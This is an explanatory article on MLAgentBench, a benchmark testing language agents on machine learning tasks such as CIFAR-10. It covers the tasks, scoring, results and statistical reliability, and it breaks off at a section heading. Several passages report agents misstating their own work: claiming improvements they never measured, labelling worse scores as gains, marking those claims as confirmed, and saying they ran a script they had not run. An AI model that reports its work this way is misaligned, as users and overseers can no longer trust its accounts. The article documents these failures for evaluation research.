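# MLAgentBench: measuring language agents' ability to run machine learning experiments

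## What does MLAgentBench ask an agent to do, and how does it score the result?

MLAgentBench is a benchmark, a fixed set of tests, for AI agents that carry out machine learning experiments. Qian Huang, Jian Vora, Percy Liang and Jure Leskovec of Stanford University released it in October 2023. In a typical task, an agent receives a dataset, a short written goal and a training script that works but not very well. The agent has to produce a better model without human help. A program grades the files the agent leaves behind.

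In this setting, a machine learning experiment is a short loop. Someone writes a script that trains a model by adjusting its internal numbers to fit a set of examples. The script then tests the model on examples not used in training and prints a score, such as the share of images classified correctly. The experimenter reads the score, changes something and runs the script again. The change might be a larger network, a different way of preparing the data, more passes through the data (epochs) or a new learning rate, which controls the size of each adjustment. Many changes make the model worse or break the script, so improving the score depends on choosing each change sensibly.

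A language model only produces text. It becomes an agent when programmers put it in a loop where the model writes an action, a program carries it out, and the result goes into the model's next prompt. That program, called the scaffold, also builds the prompts, supplies the tools and keeps some record of earlier steps, since the model retains nothing between calls. MLAgentBench keeps its tasks separate from the scaffold so that other people can use their own, but it also introduces one, ResearchAgent.

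In *Benchmarking Large Language Models as AI Research Agents*, Huang, Vora and colleagues (2023) started from the broader question of whether an AI system could do research, which means coming up with an idea and testing it properly. This ability is hard to test in most sciences because experiments are slow and expensive, and their outcomes are hard to quantify. Machine learning avoids much of this difficulty because its experiments are fairly quick, run entirely on a computer and end in a clear metric, while the agent can still write and run any code it likes. They also wanted agents that could handle the engineering, so that researchers could hand over ideas to be implemented and tested, and so try many more of them. They briefly add a safety argument that developers were already connecting poorly understood agents to the internet and to personal data, and that a benchmark offers a contained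 place to observe such agents.

The tasks are narrower than the project's aim. In nearly all of them, the question, dataset and metric are already chosen, and the agent's job is to improve the result on that metric. The paper calls this machine learning engineering, and its change of title also suggests this narrower scope.

The first version came out on 5 October 2023, with 15 tasks and agents based on GPT-4 and Claude-1. Huang and colleagues presented it on 15 December 2023 at a workshop of NeurIPS, a major machine learning conference. The conference version, *MLAgentBench* (Huang, Vora and colleagues, 2024), followed at ICML, another major conference, in the week of 21 July 2024. It cut the suite to 13 tasks and tested seven models: three generations of Claude, GPT-4, GPT-4-turbo, Gemini-Pro and Mixtral. Its full title drops "AI research agents" and uses "language agents" and "machine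 learning experimentation", which describes the tasks better.

The two versions are easy to confuse because the online preprint kept its original date when the authors replaced the text. *MLAgentBench* (2023) therefore has the later title and an abstract with results for Claude 3 Opus, a model that did not exist in 2023. A citation with that year can refer to either set of tasks and results.

### One task from start to finish

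The easiest task to follow uses CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, such as ships and frogs. Researchers have used it to test image classifiers since 2009. Like every task in the benchmark, the CIFAR-10 task consists of a description and a set of files.

The description is a few sentences long. The agent has to improve on the performance of the model in train.py by more than 10%, train for no more than 10 epochs, and save its predictions for the test images in submission.csv, with a probability for every class for each image. Other descriptions limit the size of the model, and some include a hint about method. The one for film reviews, for example, mentions fine-tuning BERT, an older language model that was already a standard tool for such work.

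A small omission in a task description can spoil a run. While developing the benchmark, Huang and colleagues watched an agent work on a medical forecasting task scored by SMAPE, an error metric. The description did not say that lower scores are better, and the agent raised the score from 61.40 to 76.16 and recorded this as an improvement. The people who wrote the task were at least as responsible for the failure as the agent, and Huang and colleagues concluded that a description has to specify which file and which metric count.

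The files include the data, notes on the data and the metric, and usually starter code. Agents should not need to browse the web. For CIFAR-10, the starter code is a script of about 100 lines that trains a small neural network, with two convolutional layers and three fully connected ones, for five epochs. It classifies a little over half of the test images correctly, which leaves a lot of room for improvement. As a rule, agents receive test data without the answers, but the CIFAR-10 script downloads the labelled test images and prints the accuracy on them after every epoch, so an agent can see roughly the score that will decide its grade.

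When a run begins, the environment copies the task's files into a new workspace folder, where the agent works on the copies. The grading script is in a separate folder that the agent cannot see.

From then on the agent acts by sending the environment the name of an action and its arguments, and it gets a piece of text back. If it asks to read train.py, the text is the content of the file. The basic actions are:

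- read, write, append to, copy or edit a file, and undo an edit;
- run a Python script, which returns whatever the script prints, or the error message if it crashes;
- declare a final answer, which ends the run.

The list of actions is short, but it includes running Python, which covers almost anything a researcher would do at a keyboard. A scaffold can also combine several basic actions into a larger one. ResearchAgent, for example, has an action that reads a script, passes it to a second language model with instructions for editing it, and saves the new version to disk.

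A run also ends when the agent reaches its limit on actions or time. In the first version, Huang and colleagues allowed 50 actions to agents based on Claude-1 but only 30 to those based on GPT-4, because calls to GPT-4 cost more, so the two models were not tested on equal terms. Starting a script counts as one action however long the training takes, so the action limit restricts how many attempts an agent can make, but only the time limit restricts how long they run.

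After each action, the environment saves the action, the text it returned and a snapshot of the whole workspace in an interaction trace. The trace breaks bundled actions into basic ones, which makes runs with different scaffolds comparable, and it lets anyone find the step where a run went wrong.

Grading uses the last snapshot. For most tasks the hidden script opens submission.csv and compares the predictions with the true answers. What the agent says about its own work doesn't affect the score, and the one complete CIFAR-10 run printed in the first version shows why this is a good rule. An agent based on Claude-1 tried a higher learning rate, which ruined the model, and then an edit meant to add dropout, a common guard against overfitting, after which accuracy fell slightly. Next it widened the two convolutional layers, from 6 and 16 filters to 32 and 64, and test accuracy rose from 52.53%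 to 64.31%. The agent then wrote a new script to save the predictions, noted in its plan that it had run this script, and declared its final answer without running it. The script would have crashed anyway, since it calls a PyTorch function on a NumPy array. This didn't hurt the result, because the previous script had already written a submission.csv with the wider network's predictions, and that file was still in the workspace.

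### The tasks

The 15 tasks in the first version fall into six categories, two of which come from Kaggle, a website that hosts data science competitions.

| Category | Task | What the agent has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Canonical | cifar10 | Improve a small image classifier |
| Canonical | imdb | Write a model that tells favourable film reviews from unfavourable ones |
| Canonical | ogbn-arxiv | Improve a model that predicts the subject of papers in a citation network |
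| Classic Kaggle | house-price | Predict house prices from a table of features |
| Classic Kaggle | spaceship-titanic | Predict the fate of passengers on a fictional spaceship |
| Recent Kaggle | parkinsons-disease | Forecast the course of Parkinson's disease in patients |
| Recent Kaggle | fathomnet | Recognise sea animals in underwater photographs |
| Recent Kaggle | feedback | Grade essays by learners of English |
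| Recent Kaggle | identify-contrails | Mark the condensation trails of aircraft in satellite images |
| Current research | CLRS | Train a model to imitate classic algorithms on graphs and lists |
| Current research | BabyLM | Train a language model on about 10 million words |
| Code speed | llama-inference | Make the language model Llama 7B generate text faster |
| Code speed | vectorization | Speed up an image model that wastes time in loops |
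| Research tools | literature-review-tool | Write a tool that reviews literature with a language model's help |
| Research tools | bibtex-generation | Write a tool that produces BibTeX reference entries from a sketch |

The tasks deliberately vary in age. Thousands of tutorials and repositories cover CIFAR-10 or the house-price competition, and the training data of any language model trained on the web includes many of them. MLAgentBench also includes four recent Kaggle competitions, which opened between two and ten months before the first version, to test how agents handle problems whose solutions were probably not in the models' training data. Researchers had not yet agreed on a best approach to CLRS or BabyLM, so the training data could not contain a standard solution.

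The tasks also differ in how much the agent is given at the start. For cifar10 and ogbn-arxiv, the agent improves a model that already runs. For imdb, fathomnet and the two classic Kaggle competitions, the starter code does not run as it stands, and the agent has to write the model. On the Kaggle tasks, it also has to work out useful features from the raw table and get the submission format right.

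The grader also measures different things on different tasks. CLRS and BabyLM require a saved model instead of a file of predictions. On the two code speed tasks, the grader times the finished code.

The two research-tool tasks have no numerical score. Huang and colleagues checked the results by hand, in what they call a preliminary evaluation, and left both tasks out of their plots. These are almost certainly the two tasks missing from the conference version, because removing them leaves exactly 13, all of which a program can grade.

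### The scores

The main score is the success rate, which is the share of runs whose final result beats the baseline by more than 10%. The baseline is normally the score a trivial agent gets by running the starter code's train.py unchanged and submitting the result. Because training involves chance, this score varies slightly between runs, so the comparison uses an average. For the four tasks where the starter code does not run, the baseline is a random guess, which gives 50% accuracy on the film review task.

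MLAgentBench scores only the final state, so an agent fails if it reaches an excellent result and later overwrites it with a bad one, or if it never produces a valid file. In the first version, each success rate comes from 25 runs per task for agents based on Claude-1 and 8 runs per task for those based on GPT-4.

"More than 10%" has two possible meanings. Take a CIFAR-10 baseline of 51.80%, a figure that appears in one of the published traces. If the gain is relative, the agent needs a tenth more than the baseline:

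51.80 × 1.10 = 56.98%

If it is absolute, the agent needs ten percentage points more:

51.80 + 10 = 61.80%

A model with 60% accuracy passes the first test and fails the second. The first version does not state which test applies, either in the task description or in the definition of the score.

The relative reading is more likely, because the same rule has to cover tasks with very different units. The code speed tasks are scored by running time, which can improve by a tenth but not by ten percentage points. The agent in the printed run seems to have read the goal as percentage points, since it reported its rise from 52.53% to 64.31% as "over 11%". The rise is 11.78 percentage points, or a relative gain of 22.4%. But that is only a language model's interpretation of an ambiguous instruction, and the run clears both thresholds anyway. The question remains open, and it matters for any result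 that falls between the two thresholds, which are almost five percentage points apart.

The second score, average improvement, is the mean change over the baseline among runs that ended with a valid submission. Runs that ended with a broken file or none are left out of this average but count as failures in the success rate, so the two scores can differ widely for the same agent. Suppose an agent makes eight attempts at CIFAR-10 from the 51.80% baseline. Three leave no valid file, three end at 54% and two at 65%. The success rate is two out of eight, or 25%, on either reading of the threshold. The average improvement over the five valid runs is 12.7% in relative terms, which looks like a pass even though six of the eight attempts failed.

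Neither number shows why a run failed, so Huang and colleagues read the traces of the CIFAR-10 runs themselves and sorted the runs by what had happened, for example whether the agent got stuck on a bug or invented a result. They had considered having GPT-3.5 do this with a list of criteria, but found grading by a language model too unreliable. They also report that reading traces helped them develop agents more than a single score did.

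MLAgentBench measures efficiency by the wall-clock time a run takes and the number of tokens it uses. Tokens are the word fragments in which language models process text, and providers charge by the token. The count includes what the scaffold sends to the model and what the model writes. The vast majority comes from the scaffold, because it resends much of the same material at every step.

A single run cost a few dollars at 2023 prices. According to the paper, the figure that matters to a user is this cost divided by the success rate. If a run costs three dollars and one in four succeeds, each success costs twelve dollars, and someone still has to check which of the four runs succeeded.

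## How did the agents work, and how well did they do?

ResearchAgent is mostly a long prompt. Huang and colleagues used existing language models without any further training.

### One step of ResearchAgent

The prompt begins with descriptions of the tools, followed by the task description, some instructions on how to do research, a template for the reply and a history of recent steps. Under these instructions, the agent should write a plan first, measure the baseline before trying to improve on it, and record a score only after running the code and seeing the output. It shouldn't install new packages, and it can submit only once.

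The template has six entries. The table shows how the model filled them in during the CIFAR-10 run printed in the first version, at the step just after an edit meant to add dropout to the training script.

| Entry | Purpose | What the model wrote |
|---|---|---|
| Reflection | Interpret the last result and explain any error | The edit is correct, and dropout should help |
| Research Plan and Status | Restate the whole plan, with confirmed results | The earlier plan, plus a note that the dropout script is ready to test |
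| Fact Check | Separate confirmed statements from guesses | The new script's performance is still unknown |
| Thought | Explain the next move | Run the new script to measure its accuracy |
| Action | Name one tool | Execute Script |
| Action Input | Give the tool's arguments | The file name train_dropout.py |

The scaffold passes the last two entries to the environment. In this case the environment ran the script, which finished with a test accuracy of 49.34%, and the printed output went into the next prompt. The order of the entries matters because a language model writes its reply from beginning to end, so the interpretation, plan and reason it has already written influence its choice of action.

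Two earlier methods inspired parts of this format. Thought comes from ReAct, a 2022 method by Shunyu Yao and colleagues in which a model alternates between written reasoning and actions. Reflection comes from Reflexion, a 2023 method by Noah Shinn and colleagues in which an agent that fails at a task writes down what went wrong and keeps the note for its next attempt. ResearchAgent writes such a note after every action, within a single attempt.

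Huang and colleagues added Fact Check because, in their early experiments, the model would edit a script and report a better score without running it. They give examples of the benefit but did not test the agent without this entry, so the size of the effect is unknown.

### Memory and helper models

A language model can only process a limited amount of text at once, and several dozen steps of plans, code and training output exceed that limit. ResearchAgent therefore keeps a Research Log. After each step, the scaffold appends a summary of the model's reply and the result to a file. For the next prompt, it retrieves the relevant parts of this file and adds the last few replies in full. The design follows the "memory stream" that Joon Sung Park and colleagues gave to simulated characters in 2023. The log is an ordinary file in the workspace, so the agent can also read or change it.

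The experiments included a variant without the log. It still retains some information, since the template requires the model to copy its whole plan, with results, from one reply to the next.

Three of ResearchAgent's actions combine several basic ones with a call to a separate language model:

- **Understand File** has the second model read a long file and report whatever is relevant to a question.
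- **Reflection**, an action with the same name as the entry in the template, has the second model read the Research Log and think about a question.
- **Edit Script** has the second model rewrite a script.

For CLRS and BabyLM, which have a lot of code, another version of Edit Script changes only a chosen range of lines. An agent can also use more than one model. In the code that Huang and colleagues released, the example command for CIFAR-10 uses GPT-4 to choose actions and edit scripts, but uses GPT-3.5-turbo, a weaker model, as the "fast" model for other calls. A "GPT-4 agent" may therefore use GPT-3.5 for some of its work.

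Edit Script saves the main model from copying out a whole program to change one line, but the second model, which makes the edit, can introduce mistakes. In the dropout step, the main model asked for a dropout layer after each of four existing layers and for no other changes. The second model inserted four lines that create dropout layers but didn't change the part of the script that passes data through the network, so the new layers were never used. The script trained the same network as before, and the fall in accuracy from 52.53% to 49.34% was chance variation between two training runs.

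The main model did not detect any of this. It had approved the edit, and after the run it wrote that dropout had improved performance, "increasing test accuracy from 52.53% to 49.34%". The template's Fact Check is meant to cover every factual statement added to the plan, but the model only confirmed, correctly, that the numbers were right. It did not check the claim that they were an improvement.

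A limit on another tool may have caused a later mistake in the same run. The action for reading a script shows at most 100 lines at a time, and the CIFAR-10 script has 106. The agent read the first 100 and never requested the last six, which contained the working code for saving predictions. Most of those lines appeared later in the printout of an edit, but the agent still replaced them with its own code, which would have crashed.

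### The results of 2023

The first experiment compared six agents. Four were versions of ResearchAgent, using either GPT-4 or Claude-1, each with and without the Research Log. The other two were AutoGPT, a popular open-source project for general-purpose agents, and a ReAct agent from LangChain, a toolkit for building agents. Both used Claude-1. The GPT-4 agents had 8 runs per task, and the Claude-1 agents had 25.

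GPT-4 did best on almost every task, even though it was allowed fewer actions. Its best result was on ogbn-arxiv, where the task is to predict the subjects of papers. It succeeded there almost 90% of the time, which must mean seven of its eight runs, and improved on the baseline by 48.18% on average. Claude-1 did better than GPT-4 on house-price.

On the recent Kaggle competitions and BabyLM, the success rate was between 0 and 30%. None of the six agents succeeded on BabyLM, as the Stanford AI Index's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2024* (2024), a yearly survey of the field, noted. No run completed either of the two research-tool tasks, although a few had only minor bugs left. The older tasks are also simpler, so these results can't show whether the agents did worse on the recent tasks because those tasks were less familiar or because they were harder.

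ResearchAgent, AutoGPT and the LangChain agent all ran on Claude-1, so their scaffolds can be compared. ResearchAgent had a much higher success rate than the other two on cifar10, ogbn-arxiv, house-price, spaceship-titanic and CLRS. On the other eight scored tasks, every Claude-1 agent had a success rate close to zero, which Huang and colleagues say makes a definite conclusion difficult. ResearchAgent also had an advantage because the same people designed both it and the benchmark, but only adapted the other two agents.

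### Why memory sometimes hurt

Agents did significantly better without the Research Log on the easier tasks (cifar10, imdb and ogbn-arxiv). On cifar10, Claude-1 without the log could even beat the stronger GPT-4 with it.

Huang and colleagues suggest two explanations. On a simple task, a long history may distract the model, which would do better to make one small change at a time and keep whatever works. They also observed that agents with the log tended to attempt larger changes and then got stuck debugging them. Both explanations are plausible and fit the CIFAR-10 run printed in the paper, in which the agent had no log. Over eleven steps, the agent tried three small edits to the original script and kept the only one that helped, and its plan was enough to keep track of this. But no experiment tested either explanation separately, for example by giving the agent a shorter log.

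The log generally seemed to help on harder tasks, but the evidence for this is weaker. Claude-1 hardly ever succeeded on most of them with any scaffold, so much of the comparison depends on GPT-4's eight runs per task.

### The results of 2024

Huang and colleagues tested stronger models for the conference version, using an agent they describe simply as based on ReAct. Of the seven models, Claude 3 Opus had the highest average success rate, 37.5% across 13 tasks, ahead of GPT-4 and GPT-4-turbo. Success rates ranged from 100% on well-established older datasets to 0% on some recent Kaggle competitions.

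*MLR-Copilot* (2024), a paper by another team, gives more detail on GPT-4's performance on individual tasks. It introduced a different agent and tested it on five tasks, four of them from MLAgentBench, with eight trials each and the same threshold of a 10% improvement. The agent received human instructions as it worked, so its scores are not directly comparable with ResearchAgent's. The table shows the four shared tasks.

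| Task | GPT-4: success rate | Claude 2.1: success rate | GPT-4: average improvement | Claude 2.1: average improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| imdb | 50.0% | 12.5% | 78.5% | 67.3% |
| spaceship-titanic | 62.5% | 75.0% | 45.8% | 48.4% |
| feedback | 25.0% | 12.5% | 49.2% | 55.3% |
| identify-contrails | 12.5% | 0.0% | 10.0% | 4.6% |

GPT-4 succeeded more often than Claude 2.1 on three of the four tasks, but their average improvements were much closer, and Claude 2.1's was slightly higher on two tasks. On feedback, the essay-grading task, Claude 2.1 had an average improvement of 55.3% although only one of its eight trials succeeded. The average almost certainly leaves out most of the failed trials, as MLAgentBench's own score does. The two models therefore differed mainly in how often they produced a good result, and their good results were about equally good.

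Even with human instructions, GPT-4 reached the threshold on identify-contrails, one of the recent Kaggle competitions, in only one trial out of eight.

### How the runs failed

Huang and colleagues sorted most of the CIFAR-10 runs of 2023 into five categories:

- **Hallucination:** the agent claims to know something it has not checked, or invents a result.
- **Debugging:** the agent breaks the code and can't repair it, usually because of mismatched array shapes, wrong variable names or bad indentation.
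- **Token length:** the prompt grows too long for the language model.
- **Bad plan:** the agent's plan doesn't lead to any direct progress.
- **Success:** the agent completes the task, recognises that it has done so and declares a final answer.

The last category is stricter than the success rate, which also counts a run that leaves a good file behind by luck.

Claude-1 got stuck debugging in 10 of its 25 runs (40%) and hallucinated in 5 (20%). The debugging failures often began with an overly ambitious edit. The Reflection action sometimes brought the agent back to the main problem, but some agents kept reflecting and stopped doing anything else.

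In the clearest case of hallucination, the agent started from a baseline accuracy of 51.80%. It raised the learning rate to 0.3, trained for ten epochs and got 26.35%. It then wrote in its plan that this "improves over baseline by 10%", with the baseline figure listed just above. Under Fact Check, it repeated the claim and marked it as confirmed because it had run the script and seen the output. As with dropout, the agent drew a false comparison from a real result. Requiring every number to come from an actual run would not prevent this kind of error, but a line of code comparing the two scores could catch it.

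GPT-4 mostly avoided hallucination and debugging problems, and its failures were more often due to bad plans. Agents usually made these plans in the first few steps and then found it hard to recover. This does not show that GPT-4 planned worse than Claude-1, because each run has only one label, so a model that rarely gets stuck on bugs will have a larger share of its failures in the other categories. The pattern does suggest that a model that writes better code still needs to choose better experiments, and ResearchAgent's format gives it little help with that beyond asking for a plan.

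### What a success costs

The GPT-4 agents used fewer tokens than the others, which Huang and colleagues attribute to the agents finishing the task and submitting early. Their lower cap on actions must have contributed too. The first version of the paper gives the saving as 119.1%, which is impossible, since a saving of 100% would mean using no tokens. Perhaps the other agents used 119.1% more than GPT-4 did. The GPT-4 agents took longer, because OpenAI's service was slower to respond and the agents spent more time running experiments.

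*BudgetMLAgent* (2024) tested a cheaper system of several agents on some of the MLAgentBench tasks. It calculates the dollar cost of a run by multiplying the tokens the model reads and the tokens it writes by their respective prices, then adding the two. It uses the prices of Claude Instant, a smaller and cheaper model, for Claude-1, so its estimates for that agent are probably too low.

As an illustration, suppose an agent takes 30 steps, and at each step the model reads 4,000 tokens and writes 500. If reading costs 3 cents per thousand tokens and writing costs 6 cents, the run costs:

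30 × (4 × $0.03 + 0.5 × $0.06) = 30 × $0.15 = $4.50

Four-fifths of this pays for text the model reads. The sum leaves out the computer that trains the models.

Dividing this cost by the success rate gives the average price of one success:

| Success rate | Average runs per success | Cost per success at $4.50 a run |
|---|---|---|
| 87.5% | 1.14 | $5.14 |
| 25% | 4 | $18.00 |
| 12.5% | 8 | $36.00 |

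The first row corresponds to GPT-4 on ogbn-arxiv, and the other two fall within the range for recent Kaggle tasks. The calculation gives no price for BabyLM because no run succeeded.

Dividing the cost per run by the success rate can change which of two models is cheaper. An agent that costs $1.50 a run and succeeds 5% of the time costs $30 per success, while one that costs $4.50 a run and succeeds 25% of the time costs $18.

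## How far can the scores be trusted?

The cost per success depends on the success rate, and GPT-4's success rates come from only eight runs per task. The outcome of a single run therefore changes a rate by 12.5 percentage points. GPT-4's best result, almost 90% on ogbn-arxiv, would have been 75% if one more run had failed.

### Eight runs

A 95% confidence interval gives a range for the true success rate, the rate an agent would show over a very large number of runs. If the method is sound, 95% of the intervals it produces contain the true rate. The usual method adds and subtracts about two standard errors from the observed rate, which is unreliable for samples this small. For 7 successes in 8 runs, it gives a range of 65% to 110%. For 0 in 8, it gives a range from 0% to 0%, but eight failures don't prove that the agent can never succeed.

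Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tried the usual method on simulated results for which they knew the true rate. Even with 100 results per sample, its 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. For pass/fail results from one model, they recommend a Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval, and *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) also prefers Wilson. With p for the observed rate, n for the number of runs and z = 1.96, the Wilson interval is:

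(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

For 7 successes in 8 runs, this becomes:

(0.875 + 0.240 ± 0.332) / 1.480 = 0.53 to 0.98

| Successes | Observed rate | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|
| 7 in 8 | 87.5% | 53% to 98% |
| 2 in 8 | 25% | 7% to 59% |
| 0 in 8 | 0% | 0% to 32% |
| 0 in 25 | 0% | 0% to 13% |

A GPT-4 agent that failed all eight of its BabyLM runs could still have a true success rate of almost one in three. The cost estimates are also uncertain, since the earlier figure of $18 per success is based on two successes in eight runs, and the true cost could be anywhere from about $8 to $63.

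The ogbn-arxiv figure is probably also a little high because it is GPT-4's best result across 13 scored tasks, and the highest of several noisy results is usually partly due to luck.

An average over all 13 tasks varies less by chance, because it draws on 104 runs for each GPT-4 agent. Its standard error is at most about five percentage points, but that measures only chance variation between runs on these tasks. Bowyer and colleagues warn against treating results from different kinds of task as one large sample. Because the rates vary so much between tasks, the average is a poor guide to how an agent would do on a new one.

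GPT-4 was limited to 30 actions and Claude-1 to 50, which complicates the comparison between them. This difference can't explain GPT-4's lead, since the lower limit put it at a disadvantage, but it might explain part of Claude-1's better result on house-price.

### Beating a random guess

On imdb, house-price, spaceship-titanic and fathomnet, the baseline is a random guess, so the threshold for success is low. Random guessing on imdb gives 50% accuracy, so an agent succeeds with just over 55% if the required 10% improvement is relative, or 60% if it means percentage points. In the MLR-Copilot trials, GPT-4 improved on the imdb baseline by 78.5% on average, to an accuracy of about 89%, so a classifier could do far worse and still pass.

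On house-price, an agent might pass without using any information about individual houses. If the random guesses have the same average and spread as the real prices, predicting the average price for every house reduces the root-mean-square error by a factor of √2, or 29%, well over the threshold.

There is a case for such a low bar, since the agent starts without a working model. Claude-1's agents had success rates close to zero on imdb and fathomnet, so the bar was hard enough to clear in 2023. But the average success rate combines these tasks, where success means building a working model, with tasks like cifar10, where it means improving a model that already works.

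### What pass/fail grading hides

A success rate reduces each run to a pass or a fail. *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks* (Dong, Zhan and Hu, 2026) re-scored published runs from eight other agent benchmarks to study what information this loses. The clearest case is ALE-Bench, a set of 40 programming contests. Its official score has no pass mark and separates the ten best models into three statistically distinct groups. When a run instead counted as a pass if it matched the median human contestant, all ten models tied, although nearly half of all runs on the benchmark had beaten that contestant.

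A single pass mark only distinguishes models whose ability is close to it. Raising the pass mark to the contest winner's score separated the newer models into two groups, but 89% of the older models then scored zero on every contest.

Dong and colleagues propose a graded score. For a quantity such as speed, it is:

log(result / baseline) / log(reference / baseline)

On a graded scale, the baseline scores 0 and a strong reference solution scores 1. A solution that beats the reference scores higher, up to 3, and an invalid one scores 0. Suppose the starter code for MLAgentBench's vectorization task takes 100 seconds and an expert's version takes 20. One agent cuts the time to 89 seconds and another cuts it to 10. Both pass the 10% improvement threshold, but their graded scores are 0.07 and 1.43.

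MLAgentBench's graded measure, average improvement, leaves out invalid runs. In the earlier example of eight CIFAR-10 attempts, counting the three invalid runs as zero would reduce the average from 12.7% to 8%.

How much information pass/fail grading loses depends on how close the agents are to the passing threshold. On MLE-bench, another benchmark in the study, pass/fail grading already separated the best models, and graded scores did slightly worse. Graded scores probably would have done little to separate the best agents on MLAgentBench in 2023, when most agents failed most tasks. By 2024 the best success rate on the older datasets was 100%, so it can no longer show progress on them.

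Pass/fail grading also hides near misses. In MLAgentBench, a 9% improvement counts the same as a script that crashed. In *Act As a Real Researcher* (2026), a suite of research benchmarks, runs with a grade of zero still passed 52–66% of their test cases on average. Pass/fail grading affects the scores more than the agents' ranking, at least in the data of *Messier* (2026). On one of its three benchmarks, only 0.17% of runs passed every check, while the average run passed 29% of them, yet the two ways of scoring ranked the agents almost identically.

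### Wording

A run can also fail because the agent misunderstands the metric. On the Parkinson's task, the agent increased its SMAPE because the description did not say that lower was better. SMAPE stands for symmetric mean absolute percentage error, so a competent data scientist would know from the name that it should be reduced. The mistake therefore reflects a gap in the agent's knowledge as well as in the instructions, but the success rate only records a failure.

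The CIFAR-10 task asks for an improvement of more than 10%, which gives the agent a reason to stop once it gets there. In the printed run, the agent finished after 11 of its 50 possible steps, when it believed it had passed the target. The average improvement on that task may therefore reflect the target more than the best model the agent could have built.

### Familiar or easy?

Agents did well on old datasets and badly on recent Kaggle competitions. In 2023, Huang and colleagues described those competitions as unavailable during the models' pretraining, which suggests that the agents had relied on solutions they had seen. This problem is called contamination, which means that the text a model learned from contains a test's data or solutions. In the 2024 abstract, Huang and colleagues more cautiously call the competitions "created potentially after the underlying LM was trained".

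The recent competitions are also harder, which could explain the failures. Spaceship-titanic and feedback, the essay-grading task, both come from 2022 Kaggle competitions. In the MLR-Copilot trials, GPT-4 succeeded in five of eight trials on spaceship-titanic and two of eight on feedback. Age can explain little of this gap. Difficulty may explain more, since spaceship-titanic is an introductory exercise with a random guess as its baseline, but with eight trials each the gap could also be chance.

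Better evidence would come from tasks that differ only in how familiar they are to the agent. Researchers could make a dataset from photographs of ten new classes of object, as easy to classify as CIFAR-10, and see whether agents do worse on it. They could also compare old and new competitions that take an expert about the same number of hours, or disguise a familiar task and check whether the score falls.

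Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues (2024) tested the effect of disguising the competitions in *MLE-bench*, an OpenAI benchmark that uses 75 Kaggle competitions and counts a run as a success if its score would have won a medal. They rewrote all 75 descriptions to remove the competition's name, any mention of Kaggle and other unnecessary text. GPT-4o won medals in 8.5% of attempts with the original descriptions and 8.4% with the rewritten ones.

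They also measured how familiar GPT-4o's base model was with each competition by averaging the probability it gave to each token of the competition's main page and its five most popular discussion posts. Models tend to give higher probabilities to text from their training data. Familiarity did not correlate with performance.

This is good evidence against a large effect, but it does not rule out a moderate one. The standard errors of the two medal rates were 0.6 and 1.0 points, so a true drop of about 2.4 points, more than a quarter of the score, would fit the data. The rewritten descriptions may also not have hidden which competitions they came from. The only one that the paper prints in full, for a chemistry competition, keeps the original file names and the distinctive column name "scalar_coupling_constant", either of which a model might recognise. GPT-4o won few medals on competitions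 after 2022, but Chan and colleagues note that these are often more challenging, which could also explain the result. MLAgentBench has the same problem. In slides for the ICLR conference, Chan and colleagues call contamination "still a worry".

Their result also doesn't easily apply to CIFAR-10, because they deliberately avoided datasets in wide use outside Kaggle and CIFAR-10 is one of the most widely used. An agent that knows what usually works on CIFAR-10 has the same advantage as an experienced researcher. It is unclear how much of its success would carry over to a dataset that nobody has written about.

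### Model or scaffold?

Chan and colleagues also ran GPT-4o on the same competitions in three scaffolds: ResearchAgent, which they call MLAB; OpenHands, a general-purpose scaffold for software agents; and AIDE, a scaffold built for Kaggle competitions. AIDE generates many solutions and keeps improving the promising ones.

| Scaffold | Valid submission | Above the median human | Medal |
|---|---|---|---|
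| ResearchAgent | 44.3% | 1.9% | 0.8% |
| OpenHands | 52.0% | 7.1% | 4.4% |
| AIDE | 54.9% | 14.4% | 8.7% |

AIDE's medal rate is more than ten times ResearchAgent's, but their shares of valid submissions differ by about ten percentage points, so most of the difference in medals came from the quality of the solutions. ResearchAgent's 0.8% of about 225 attempts is roughly two medals, which makes the exact ratio unreliable, but the gap is far too large to be chance.

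One reason is that ResearchAgent and OpenHands tended to end their runs early, sometimes within minutes, although the prompt told them to keep improving for the full 24 hours. AIDE keeps prompting the model for a better solution until the time runs out or it has produced 500 solutions. ResearchAgent also often tried to inspect files thousands of lines long, which filled the model's context window, the limited amount of text it can process at once.

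These results came after Chan and colleagues had repaired ResearchAgent. They gave it a tool for checking the format of a submission, shortened the output of its file tools and rewrote the description of the final-answer action to discourage early stopping.

ResearchAgent's designers, however, built it for runs of at most 50 actions. An agent that stops once it has passed MLAgentBench's threshold saves tokens without lowering its success rate, and Huang and colleagues counted early submission in GPT-4's favour. On MLE-bench, though, stopping early loses medals. On MLRC-Bench, which uses open research problems, the best agent tested was a Gemini model running in ResearchAgent.

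Sometimes a grading error produces the entire gap between two scaffolds. *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards* (2026) traces a 13-point gap on another leaderboard to grading code that recorded some of one scaffold's runs as failures without grading them. MLAgentBench is less exposed to this error because it grades the last snapshot of the files, however the run ended.

A score on MLAgentBench measures a model in a particular scaffold with a set limit on actions. A success shows that the model can do the task under those conditions, but a failure is harder to interpret, because the same model might succeed in a scaffold that handles long files better or doesn't let it stop so soon. The zeros on BabyLM and the recent Kaggle competitions are therefore weak evidence that GPT-4 or Claude 3 Opus could not do those tasks.

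## How do later tests of AI research ability compare with it?

In 2023 Huang and colleagues presented MLAgentBench as the first benchmark of its kind. *BuggyMLE* (2026), a paper on making machine learning tasks harder by planting bugs in them, also lists MLAgentBench first in its history of such benchmarks, followed by MLGym, MLE-Dojo and MLS-Bench. MLE-Dojo has more than 200 tasks. The Stanford AI Index featured MLAgentBench in its 2024 edition, but the agents section of the 2025 edition instead lists RE-Bench, which includes scores from human experts.

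MLAgentBench has no human scores. If an agent raises CIFAR-10 accuracy from the starter code's 52% to 64%, the benchmark doesn't show how well an engineer would have done with the same script in the same time. Two benchmarks from late 2024 included that comparison, which AI companies by then wanted for a reason of their own.

### Why AI companies began to track this ability

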